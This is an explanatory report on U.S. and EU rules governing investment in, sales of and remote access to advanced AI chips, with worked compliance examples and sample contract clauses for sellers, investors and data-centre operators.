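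### Ownership and income in the outbound rules

Under the outbound rules, a company's status depends first on its ties to China, whether or not anyone has listed it. A company with its headquarters, principal place of business or place of incorporation in China is a "person of a country of concern". The Treasury Department's *Person of a country of concern* (2024) gives the same status to a company elsewhere if such persons together hold at least 50 per cent of its voting interest, its board's voting power or its equity. The status also passes to any company that these companies own at least half of.

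This test is broader than the sanctions test because it also counts voting power on the board. In one of Treasury's examples, a company based outside China has ten directors with equal votes. Six are Chinese citizens who are neither citizens nor permanent residents of the United States. Because those six hold 60 per cent of the board's votes, the company is a person of a country of concern, and it would be one even if Americans owned every share.

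Such a company becomes a covered foreign person only if it also works on a listed technology. A subsidiary therefore does not become covered just because its parent is. The U.S. Treasury gives the example of Company R, a Chinese company that does no covered work, and its sole owner, Company S, which does. An American investor may generally buy shares in R, unless they know the money is meant for S.

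A different test extends the restriction upwards, to companies that hold stakes in covered companies. Such a company is covered if more than half of its revenue, net income, capital expenditure or operating expenses is attributable to covered companies, even if it has no Chinese owners. In Treasury's example, Company N owns 10 per cent of Company O and 10 per cent of Company P, both covered. O provides 30 per cent of N's net income and P provides 21 per cent. The total is 51 per cent, so N is a covered foreign person.

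A covered company's share counts toward the total only if that company provides at least $50,000. If N's net income were $1 million, O would provide $300,000 and P $210,000, and both would count. If it were $200,000, P would provide only $42,000, so only O's 30 per cent would count and N would not be covered. Shares of different financial measures cannot be added together either. If O accounted for 30 per cent of N's capital expenditure instead of its net income, N would not be covered, because neither measure would exceed 50 per cent.

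To apply this test, investors need N's audited accounts for the latest available year, and often a breakdown that the published accounts do not contain. They may ask N to represent what share of each measure comes from covered companies. If the shares are below the threshold, they also need to know how N will use the money. An American can invest in a company with covered Chinese subsidiaries if those subsidiaries account for less than half of each measure. But if the company's prospectus says it is raising money to fund them, the purchase counts as an indirect investment in the subsidiaries.

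Lawyers describe the ownership tests in the October 2026 proposal differently. Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026) says that the proposal would lower ownership and control thresholds. National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) says that the definition would track the current one, which uses 50 per cent tests. Both may be right, because the proposal would add companies that persons of a country of concern direct or control, and a controlling party may own much less than half of a company.

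### Control, minority stakes and hidden owners

The table shows how the current tests apply to a Singapore company that develops a covered AI system. It assumes that the company has a Chinese shareholder on both the SDN List and the Entity List, and that the Affiliates Rule is back in force.

| The Chinese shareholder's position | Sanctions and Affiliates Rule | Outbound rules |
|---|---|---|
| Owns 50 per cent of the shares | Covered | Covered |
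| Owns 49 per cent and holds six of ten board votes | Not covered, but a red flag for exporters | Covered |
| Owns 30 per cent, holds four of ten board votes and has a contract that lets it direct management | Not covered, but a red flag for exporters | Covered if the shareholder acts for the Chinese government, otherwise not |
| Secretly owns 60 per cent through a nominee | Covered, and a seller can be liable without knowing | Covered, but an investor is liable only if it knew or had reason to know |

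The most obvious gap in the sanctions and export tests is that they don't cover control without ownership. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) confirms that board seats and management rights do not bring a company under the Affiliates Rule, though ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* reports Commerce's warning that such ties are a red flag. The outbound investment rules cover control through the board, but they cover control by contract only when the Chinese government holds that control.

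A listed owner can also work out from a fixed threshold how much of a company it needs to sell to avoid the restriction. Commerce considered this and asked for comments on whether 50 per cent was too high. It can still put a company with a 49 per cent listed owner on the Entity List by name, and it warns exporters that it may also list companies in which listed owners hold large minority stakes. A cautious seller can set a lower limit in the contract, such as 25 per cent, or refuse any buyer with a listed owner. The seller would lose some lawful sales, but a small change in the buyer's shareholdings would be less likely to make the next delivery a violation.

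Hidden owners are a harder problem, because no ownership threshold works if the reported percentages are false. A nominee can hold shares for a listed company without any public record, and Troutman Pepper Locke points out that no screening tool has complete ownership data. The buyer's representation may then be the only evidence of who owns the buyer, but under strict liability it would not excuse the seller. Troutman Pepper Locke asks whether Commerce would penalise an exporter whose screening tool had found nothing wrong, and doubts that full compliance would be feasible if Commerce did.

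## Chip sales: end-use statements and bans on re-export

A chip seller can use a declaration of ownership to learn who its buyer is, but not where the chips will go next. For that, it needs an end-use statement, in which the buyer declares who will use the chips, where, and for what.

### One shipment, contract by contract

Suppose an American designer sells 800 AI processors, equivalent to Nvidia's H200, to a server maker in Taiwan. The server maker builds them into 100 servers and sells those for $30 million to a distributor in Japan, which resells them to a data centre near Osaka. U.S. law does not ordinarily require a licence to send such chips to Taiwan or Japan unless the user or its parent company is from China or another restricted country. The servers could therefore reach Osaka without an official reviewing any of the sales. Most of the questions the parties ask each other would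 come from *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued to chip sellers in May 2025.

The designer gives notice in its contract with the server maker that U.S. export law applies to the processors, and names the destinations that need a licence. The server maker states where it and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and promises to comply with U.S. export law and to impose the same duty on whoever buys the servers. The designer may check little beyond this if it has supplied the same factory for years, but it still needs information about the next sale. On the form that BIS suggests, a customer can say that it will use the items itself, resell them to a named buyer, hold them in stock, or rent out their computing power. A server maker that builds to order can name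 the distributor, but one that builds for stock cannot, so the designer needs a contractual promise that it will report the buyer later.

The distributor then signs an end-use statement for the server maker, naming the data centre and the address where the servers will be installed. If the distributor is a new customer, the server maker asks for its business licence and looks up when it was founded, because BIS suggests checking whether a company appeared after the first chip controls of October 2022. The server maker also compares the Japanese and English versions of the distributor's website, looks for a listed company at the same address, and checks that the phone number belongs to the right country. These checks take little effort, but they will catch careless shell companies more often than careful ones.

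The data centre's statements are the easiest to verify. BIS advises sellers to ask for a written attestation that the end user is allowed to operate on the premises and that the building can run the servers. Each server in this example would draw up to about 10 kilowatts, so 100 of them would need up to about a megawatt, not counting cooling. The distributor can ask to see the electricity contract, and BIS also recommends a site visit or an independent auditor. A data centre that rents out computing power should also attest that it does not let companies with Chinese headquarters train AI models on the chips. It has no later buyer, so it has to get the same promises from its tenants.

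Each of the three sellers might use a clause such as this one:

> The Buyer accepts that U.S. export law applies to the Products after delivery. The Buyer will not re-export the Products or transfer them to another user without any licence that U.S. law requires. Before each resale, the Buyer will tell the Seller its customer's name and the installation address, obtain the same undertakings from the customer in the Seller's favour, and send the Seller a copy signed by the customer. The Seller may inspect the Products at that address. The Seller may suspend deliveries, warranty service and technical support until the Buyer answers any reasonable question about where the Products are.

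### What the law does without a contract, and what the contract adds

U.S. controls apply to the chips whether or not anybody signs, so the distributor would break the law by sending the servers to Shenzhen without a licence. It could also break the law without shipping anything out of Japan. A change of end user or end use within one country counts as a transfer, and a transfer to a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence. Assembling the servers in Taiwan does not remove the controls. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a controlled chip made abroad stays under U.S. control after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign server.

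The remote access rule goes further down the supply chain, placing duties on companies that hold the chips after export, including companies outside the United States, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre starts to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, the control applies even if the data centre's current owner was not a party to the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

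The contract is still useful, partly because it gives the buyer notice of rules that a Japanese distributor, for example, might not otherwise know about. A buyer that has signed it can hardly claim ignorance later. Notice was only good practice under the 2025 guidance, but BIS now requires it for some sales. When covered chips or servers can be shipped without a licence, the seller must tell the recipient that supplying computing power above the new limit to companies from restricted countries requires one. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the seller must also say that the party using or transferring the chips for that purpose has to apply for the licence.

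The signed statement is also evidence. If the distributor writes that the servers will go to Osaka and they turn up in Shenzhen, investigators have a signed and dated false document, as they have had in some of the smuggling prosecutions. The contract also gives the seller a right to information. Without a contract, the chip designer has no general right to inspect a company's premises or demand its invoices.

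Finally, the contract gives the seller a right to suspend deliveries before anyone has proved a violation. U.S. law forbids a seller to proceed if it knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A seller that only has doubts may be liable to the customer if it refuses to deliver and to the government if it delivers, so the right to suspend allows it to wait. For foreign companies that American courts cannot easily reach, the government has its own sanction. BIS warns that it may put them on the Entity List for some kinds of AI training even if they have broken no rule.

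### The EU's compulsory clause

European Union sanctions law, by contrast, applies to EU citizens, EU companies and business done within the Union, not to goods wherever they go. A trading company in Kazakhstan that buys European electronics and ships them to Russia therefore generally breaks no EU law. To try to close this gap, Article 12g of Regulation 833/2014, the EU's main trade sanctions law against Russia, requires exporters of certain goods to put a "no re-export to Russia" clause in their contracts with buyers outside the EU. The Kazakh company would then at least be breaching its contract.

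The duty falls on EU companies and on non-EU companies whose contracts involve exports from the EU (Clifford Chance, 2024). Exporters must be able to prove to the authorities, on request, that their contracts include the clause. The duty has applied to new contracts since 20 March 2024, according to Fieldfisher, and the exemption for contracts that predate 19 December 2023 ended on 20 December 2024, according to Baker Tilly. It covers goods related to aviation and jet fuel, firearms, and a list of "common high priority items" that Russia needs for its weapons, including integrated circuits. The clause is therefore not specific to AI, and it concerns Russia, not China.

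Exporters do not need the no-re-export clause for sales to partner countries such as Japan and the United States. This leaves a gap, because the duty applies only to the sale out of the EU. If a Dutch company sells processors to a Japanese distributor without the clause, and the distributor sells them on to Kazakhstan, Article 12g has not required anyone in the chain to promise not to re-export them. A second exemption, added in 2024, covers contracts with foreign public authorities and international organisations. Thomson Reuters reports that exporters must tell their national authorities about contracts that use this exemption.

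The European Commission (2024) advises exporters not to sell covered goods to a buyer that refuses the clause. It has also published a template, which exporters may use or replace with their own wording. National Law Review reproduces the template's three main promises. The buyer's promise not to sell or re-export the goods to Russia, directly or indirectly, is absolute, but it promises only its "best efforts" to prevent third parties further down the commercial chain, including resellers, from frustrating the purpose of this ban. It also promises to run a monitoring mechanism to detect such conduct.

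The clause must include "adequate remedies" for a breach. According to Mondaq, the Commission thinks they should be "reasonably strong" and deter the buyer. Baker Tilly reads this as a right to terminate the contract immediately plus a noticeable penalty. The exporter must also inform its national authority when it learns of a breach, so the clause can give officials some information as well as giving the seller a claim.

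There is little evidence of the clause's effect. Nobody appears to have published a count of the contracts that exporters have ended, the penalties they have collected or the breaches they have reported. Figures on trade with Russia's neighbours wouldn't isolate the clause's effect, because the EU and the United States introduced other measures against circumvention in the same period. The EU did not regard the clause as enough, and in June 2024, six months after adopting Article 12g, it added a duty on EU companies to use their best efforts to stop the foreign companies they own or control from undermining the sanctions, as National Law Review describes. The Commission was still adding guidance on Article 12g that December, according to Harneys' *European Commission has updated FAQs on sanctions against Russia and Belarus* (2025).

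### The American guidance on diversion

In May 2025, BIS published 11 new red flags for advanced chips. These influence sellers because exporters have a duty to inquire once a red flag appears. BIS did not require sellers to use any particular clause, and it told companies with existing end-use statements that its suggestions were not meant to replace them.

Two of the red flags together cover most of the market. One applies when the customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, and the other when it did but has bought significantly more since. Nearly every cloud company founded during the AI boom therefore raises a red flag, whatever its intentions. As a result, a seller of AI servers has to make inquiries about almost every customer, much as an investor must under the outbound rules.

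The remaining signs better distinguish suspicious sales from ordinary ones. They are a delivery address that is only a virtual office, a mail centre named as the final recipient, a customer that won't disclose its parent company, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling. BIS adds that a customer's unwillingness to attest to something may itself be a red flag. This gives sellers a reason to ask for attestations, but a seller that expects an awkward answer has some reason not to ask, despite the rule against wilful blindness.

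### Foundries and the limits of a customer's word

A chip designer usually hires another company, called a foundry, to make its chips. Like the seller of a finished server, a foundry in Taiwan that takes an order from an unfamiliar designer has to judge whether the customer is telling the truth. The customer may claim that the design is for a modest chip when it is for a powerful AI processor for China. In January 2025, BIS decided that it could no longer leave foundries to judge such claims, and it explained why in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

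Until then, foundries had relied on a red flag for chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS found that some chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limits. A designer could also order a chip just under the transistor count and have a separate company package it into a product over the limit. Confidentiality terms in some contracts could prevent a foundry from analysing the design file, and even with the file, the foundry might struggle to work out the finished chip's performance. BIS had also seen persistent attempts at evasion through intermediaries and shell companies.

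The 2025 rule replaced reliance on the customer's word with a presumption that certain advanced logic chips handled by a foundry or packaging company are restricted data-centre processors. The company can rebut this if BIS has approved the chip's designer or the designer is "authorized" under the rule's criteria. It can also rebut it if the foundry, or a packaging company approved by BIS, attests to the characteristics of the finished chip. The attestation comes from a company that can measure the chip or has a reputation to protect with BIS, rather than from the customer whose honesty is in doubt.

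BIS has since tightened the scheme. Since 13 April 2026, a designer has kept its "authorized" status for only 180 days after applying for full approval, and the status also triggers quarterly reporting, according to ArentFox Schiff. The November 2026 rule then removed the attestation routes for designers located in, or with a parent from, China, several other groups of countries, or the five countries, including Malaysia, that BIS now treats as diversion risks. Those designers generally need to be approved or authorized. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that authorization is open only to designers headquartered in Taiwan or a country on one of two U.S. lists of partner countries. Israeli chip companies are among those affected and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

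### Promises attached to a licence for China

A licence lets the government set the terms of a sale directly. In January 2026, BIS began to consider licences for some AI chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The new policy covers chips with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's peak rate of calculation, adjusted for the size of the numbers it works with. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives a TPP of 15,832 for the H200 and 20,919 for AMD's MI325X, which is just inside the limit. Nvidia's B200 is well outside it at 36,000.

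To qualify, the exporter must certify a series of facts listed in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). These include that exports to China will not delay orders from customers in the United States, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the seller ships for use in the United States. A seller that has shipped 400,000 units for use in the United States, for example, can send at most 200,000 to China and Macau combined.

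The certifications on customers are closer to an ordinary end-use statement. The exporter must certify that the Chinese recipient will apply rigorous customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. It must describe those checks and the site's physical security, and list remote users that are located in, or have parent companies from, China or seven other countries. The checks are mainly meant to exclude parties that other parts of U.S. export law already prohibit, such as military users, and do not bar Chinese users as such. In effect, an American company has to answer to its own government for how a Chinese company will screen its customers, and it can only do so through a contract that gives it access to the recipient's records.

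BIS requires independent testing of the chip's performance rather than relying on a promise. A laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample from each shipment there before export, and it may not have a financial interest in any party to the deal. Promises are still needed for end use, because nobody can test in advance whether a data centre in Shanghai will turn away a military customer next year.

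The policy also shortens the chain of sale, because it covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes it will refuse applications for re-exports and for transfers within China (Covington, 2026). The Osaka data centre could not expect a licence to sell its used H200 servers to a Chinese company, even if an American exporter could get one to sell new H200s to the same company. The lawful route therefore runs from a seller who deals with BIS to a recipient whom that seller has described, with no foreign distributor between them.

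### What applies in December 2026

The November 2026 rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide licences that BIS never enforced. It did not announce a repeal of the May 2025 guidance, so that guidance appears to stand, although one part is out of date. The guidance linked AI training for Chinese companies to a licence only where the seller knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Training above the new limit on computing power now requires a licence whatever the model is for, except for commercial recommendation systems.

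| Measure | Who must act | What the seller has to obtain | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12g (EU) | Exporters of listed goods from the EU | A ban on re-export to Russia, with adequate remedies | Has applied since March 2024 |
| BIS diversion guidance | Sellers of advanced chips | End-use statements and data-centre attestations | A recommendation, partly overtaken by the November 2026 rule |
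| Foundry rule | Foundries and packaging companies | Proof of the designer's status, or in some cases an attestation about the finished chip | In force since January 2025, stricter since November 2026 |
| Licence policy for China | U.S. exporters of H200-class chips | Evidence of the recipient's customer checks, a list of remote users, a laboratory test | In force since 15 January 2026 |
| Remote access rule | Sellers to foreign data centres, and later holders of the chips | Records of the data centre's customer checks | In force since 19 November 2026, with comments open until 19 January 2027 |

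The new remote access rule applies when a data centre gives companies from restricted countries access to chips with a combined TPP of more than 12 million, and the 800 processors in the Osaka sale total about 12.7 million. A seller that knows the data centre plans to rent all of them to Chinese companies needs a licence. To show that it did not know, the seller is expected to have obtained information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether any customer is ultimately owned by Chinese or other restricted parties. If the data centre refuses or is unable to supply enough information, that is a red flag, and unless the seller resolves it, the law presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use.

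If the distributor and the data centre were in Malaysia, the sale would need a licence from the start. Under the exception for American-owned recipients, the seller would have to send the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a monthly report naming the parties, their ultimate parents, any additional end users, and the model and quantity of the chips. A seller can report additional end users only if its buyer has agreed to identify them. According to Holland & Knight, sales to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless every party is on a list of entities with prior approval. BIS also says it will consider import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion, so governments as well as companies now have a reason to watch resales.

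### Why the promise weakens with each resale

The designer in the example has a contract only with the server maker. If the data centre sells its servers to Shenzhen, the designer can sue the server maker, which can sue the distributor, which can sue the data centre, but each has to show that its counterparty broke a term of their contract. If the distributor left out the flow-down clause, the data centre has broken no promise. This is why the sample clause requires each customer to give its undertakings "in the Seller's favour" and asks for a signed copy. The wording may let the designer enforce the promise directly, depending on the law that governs the contract. If a copy is missing, the designer can see that something has gone wrong before the chips are lost.

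Even honest companies sometimes fail to pass contract terms on to their buyers. If chips were sold three times and each seller had a 90 per cent chance of passing on the full promise, the promise would reach the data centre about 73 per cent of the time. The true figure for diverted chips is probably lower, because smugglers look for distributors that do not ask questions. A promise of "best efforts" weakens the protection further at each sale, since a reseller can make a reasonable effort and still sell to the wrong customer.

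Money is a poor remedy for this kind of breach. Courts usually award damages for loss, and a designer that has been paid in full for its chips may struggle to show any. A fixed penalty avoids that problem but has to be large. Suppose a distributor buys a server for $300,000 and can sell it to a smuggler for $400,000. A penalty of 10 per cent of the purchase price, or $30,000, is less than a third of the $100,000 profit. If the distributor expects only a one in four chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $400,000 to outweigh the profit. Few honest distributors would sign a contract with such a penalty, and courts in some countries, including England, may refuse to enforce one that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects.

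Threatening to end supplies works better, at least against a distributor that depends on repeat orders of scarce chips. It does little to deter a shell company formed for a single purchase, so a seller gains more from checking a new customer before the first delivery than from any contractual remedy.

Sellers also have limited reason to check where their servers end up. They profit when the servers ship, and if the servers reach China, the harm falls mostly on others. A distributor may have a legitimate reason to withhold its customer's name, since the server maker could use it to sell to that customer directly next time. One solution is for the data centre to send its statement in confidence to the manufacturer, or to an auditor that reports only whether the answers were satisfactory.

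The November 2026 presumption gives sellers a stronger motive, because they can now be liable when a customer refuses to provide information or leaves gaps in it. Companies that finance data centres may come to share this motive, since Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) includes them among those the rule may affect. But a data centre that sends complete, plausible but false records would not trigger the presumption, and BIS would need some other sign that the seller knew.

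## Rented computing power: customer checks and limits on use

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip may still be able to use one. It can open an account with a data centre in Malaysia, upload its data and code, run the code on the centre's chips and download the results. The data centre does not break its promises about resale, because the chips stay where the seller delivered them.

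Export law deals badly with rented computing power because it covers the export, re-export and transfer of goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department long advised that renting out computing power was none of these. In a passage quoted by WilmerHale, it said the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, as companies built data centres there to serve customers in China.

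Renting is easier to police than selling in one respect, because a provider can close an account in minutes but a distributor cannot take back a server it has sold. This is useful only if the provider knows who is using the chips and for whom, and it learns most of this by asking customers.

### How far U.S. law reaches

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) listed three activities that may need a licence if those involved know that an AI model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The first is supplying chips to a data centre that will train the model for a company with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a U.S. arms embargo. The second is letting such a company train the model on chips the data centre already has. The third is any support or service that a U.S. person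 provides for the training, so an American engineer could break the rules without handling a chip. Because all three depend on that knowledge, a tenant planning military work had a strong incentive to claim a civilian purpose.

The November 2026 limit of 12 million TPP applies whatever the model is for and equals 758 of Nvidia's H200 chips, or 334 of its B200s. WilmerHale notes that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. Data centres that share work over a network as a single system count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between linked buildings.

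Lawyers differ in how they describe whose computing power is counted. National Law Review refers to access by "a company" from a restricted country, while WilmerHale refers to access by "companies". Suppose two unrelated Chinese tenants each rent 400 H200s at one site, for a combined 12.7 million TPP. The operator needs a licence if BIS adds the tenants together, but not if it counts each one separately. A careful operator would add them together until BIS clarifies which method applies.

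According to Holland & Knight, the restriction can also apply when a data centre rents to a company from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. The exception for commercial recommendation systems covers only systems that do nothing else. A Chinese retailer that also used the chips to write product descriptions would lose the exception, but the data centre would probably have to rely on what the retailer told it about its use.

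Operators that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

BIS also maintains that part of this was already law. Since 2023, sellers have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for" a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. BIS now reads this to include chips for a data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing power remotely, and it invites anyone who broke the rule to disclose the violation. National Law Review objects that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing power, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's position on earlier deployments contestable. The objection is a good one, since Commerce's own advice on cloud services conflicted with BIS's reading. When the Bureau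 of Industry and Security (2026) restated the 2023 requirement in May, it added that bona fide data centres could keep operating. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) explains that this included chips they had received without a valid licence, until further notice.

It is also unclear whether Congress has given BIS the power to do all of this. Attaching a condition on use to the sale of a chip is ordinary export control. Requiring an operator that bought its chips years ago to get a licence for a new tenant is easier to challenge, because the chips do not move, even if the new use counts as a transfer.

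The rule appears not to cover chips inside the United States, because it applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. It would then not cover a Chinese company that rents 1,000 chips in Virginia, although sanctions and the 2025 statement would still apply.

### Proposals that have not become law

In January 2024, the Commerce Department (2024) proposed requiring U.S. cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, under an executive order from 2021. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have had to run identification programmes, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The proposal would also have required providers to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. This requirement rested on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Commerce has never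 issued a final rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle the doubt about BIS's powers by letting it regulate remote access alongside exports, and issue licences and penalties for it. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the Act would not itself restrict any particular chip or customer, because BIS would have to write those rules afterwards. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the bill's definition of cloud infrastructure is too narrow.

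The Senate has not passed either version. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill. The Remote Access Security Act was not one of them. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

A smaller bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Meanwhile, providers can ask customers to consent to such reports in their contracts.

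### From chip owner to sub-tenant

Suppose a leasing company owns 3,000 H200 chips in a data centre near Osaka. The data centre's operator rents them all to a cloud company in Singapore, which sublets 900 to a Korean start-up. The start-up is training a model for a Chinese company. Nobody in Osaka has dealt with the Chinese company, but 900 chips come to about 14.2 million TPP, which is over the limit. The operator's contract with the cloud company might contain this clause:

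> (*Identity*) The Customer has given the Provider its own name, headquarters and ultimate parent, and those of each sub-tenant and every party for which any of them trains or supplies a model. It has also named anyone in a Restricted Country who owns or controls any of these parties. (*Uses and places*) Without the Provider's written consent, the Customer will not allow access from a Restricted Country, or give access from any location to, or for the benefit of, a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one. (*Subletting*) The Customer will obtain consent before subletting more than 50 chips to any party, and will bind every sub-tenant to these terms. (*Records*) The Customer will report each month how many chips each sub-tenant used and for how long, and will keep the records for five years. (*Audit*) An independent auditor may compare those reports with the Provider's meters.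 (*Cut-off*) The Provider may suspend access if it reasonably suspects a breach, if an authority directs it to, or if the Customer does not answer a question under this clause within three working days.

The identity paragraph covers control as well as ownership because BIS expects suppliers to find out about both. Holland & Knight thinks this may widen the usual meaning of "ultimate parent". In the example, though, the start-up's owners are all Korean, so only the question about whom the start-up trains models for would reveal the Chinese company.

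A ban on access from particular places adds little by itself, because a customer can disguise its network address and a Chinese company's staff in Singapore can log in from there. The limit on subletting matters more, because the operator has no contract with the cloud company's customers. If the cloud company will not name them to the operator, an auditor can check them in confidence, as in a chip sale.

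The operator's meters will show that one account is using 900 chips, but not who benefits. An auditor could still find a discrepancy if, for example, the cloud company had reported three sub-tenants with 300 chips each.

The leasing company may also need a licence, so its lease should require the operator to use this clause and let the owner see the answers.

The right to cut off access has to apply before training ends. Training produces the model's weights, and anyone who has these numbers can run the model elsewhere, so closing the account after the download would achieve very little. A model with 400 billion weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on a single disk. The November rule also removed the separate export control on weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had introduced.

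### What a provider could notice

How long a provider has to act depends on the size of the job. The current outbound rules prohibit American investment once a model's training reaches 10^25 operations, whatever the model is for. An H200 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but chips in large training jobs spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. If they sustain 40 per cent of that rate, or 4 × 10^14, a training run of 10^25 operations needs 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, it costs about $17 million.

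| H200 chips rented | Time needed | Combined TPP | Power for the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 386 days | 11.9 million | 0.9 megawatts |
| 3,000 | 96 days | 47 million | 3.8 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 158 million | 12.5 megawatts |

These figures are rough. Training partly in 8-bit numbers, as some developers do, could cut the times by up to half, while a less efficient team would need longer.

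A provider would know if a customer were renting 3,000 chips, because it would have allocated the servers, connected them and billed the customer about $180,000 a day. At 10,000 chips, power use exceeds 10 megawatts. The 2025 guidance on diversion called for extra review of data centres at that level, according to the law-firm alert *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. Governments can sometimes see signs of use on this scale too. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

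The 750-chip customer stays under the limit and finishes in about 13 months. BIS limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, not how much it uses in total, so the limit slows down a patient developer without stopping it.

A provider can also get clues about what kind of work a customer is running without reading the customer's data. A training run keeps nearly all the chips busy day and night, with heavy traffic between them and little to the outside. A chatbot's load rises and falls with its users' daily activity, and it constantly sends out answers. Some scientific simulations look much like training, so a provider that sees this pattern has reason to ask the customer about the work but can't conclude that it is training.

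### Government-backed assurances in the Gulf

Microsoft (2024) announced a partnership with G42, an Abu Dhabi company that it calls the sovereign AI company of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), backed by an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, which wrote it in close consultation with the U.S. and UAE governments. According to a later account by Microsoft, it covers cybersecurity and physical security, export controls and technology transfer, data protection and responsible AI, and checks on customers. Both companies must meet or exceed U.S. standards in each area. Microsoft says it changed the text after hearing from Republican and Democratic members of Congress.

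The agreement accompanied a $1.5 billion investment in G42, and Microsoft also needed export licences for its own data centres in the country. Under the Biden administration it obtained licences for the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, which it credits largely to its work on the security conditions attached to them. In September 2025 it received licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so if Microsoft calculates equivalents by TPP, the total is about 409 million. A Chinese tenant could exceed the 12 million limit by renting 3 per cent of that, so customer checks matter at least as much as physical security. Microsoft describes a compliance system based on industry auditing standards, but its account includes no audit results.

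In November 2025, Commerce authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, on condition that both meet security and reporting requirements.

The U.S. government has since replaced some individual licences with a published list of approved recipients. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out a July 2026 rule that lets UAE government agencies and named companies receive advanced chips without a licence. The list includes eight American companies and their subsidiaries, among them Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI. G42 and its affiliate Core42 are also on it, but their approval expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. To keep it, they must become U.S. companies by then or apply again. The deadline lets the government end the arrangement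 without proving a breach, which a contract's termination clause seldom allows.

Companies on the list still face the restrictions on end use. G42 may import the chips without a licence, but it would need one to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, so it must still check its tenants.

### Bans by chip makers and AI providers

Some companies refuse customers whom the law might allow. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that in November 2026 Nvidia was warning buyers about the Remote Access Security Act and had decided not to sell to those that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. That threshold matches BIS's reading of the 2023 rule but is a poor guide to the new one. A data centre with 10,000 H200s that rents a tenth of them to Chinese tenants passes Nvidia's test, yet those 1,000 chips total 15.8 million TPP and need a licence.

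AI developers sell access to finished models, so their customers do not control any chips. In September 2025, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in places it does not serve, such as China. Its earlier restrictions were based on the customer's location, so a Chinese group could have used the models through a subsidiary in Singapore.

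Anthropic's ownership test resembles the one in sanctions law, but it applies only above 50 per cent, whereas the sanctions rule applies from exactly 50 per cent. A joint venture owned equally by a Chinese company and a local partner would therefore pass Anthropic's test. Anthropic also has to find out who owns each customer, and a company that expects a refusal can buy access through an intermediary.

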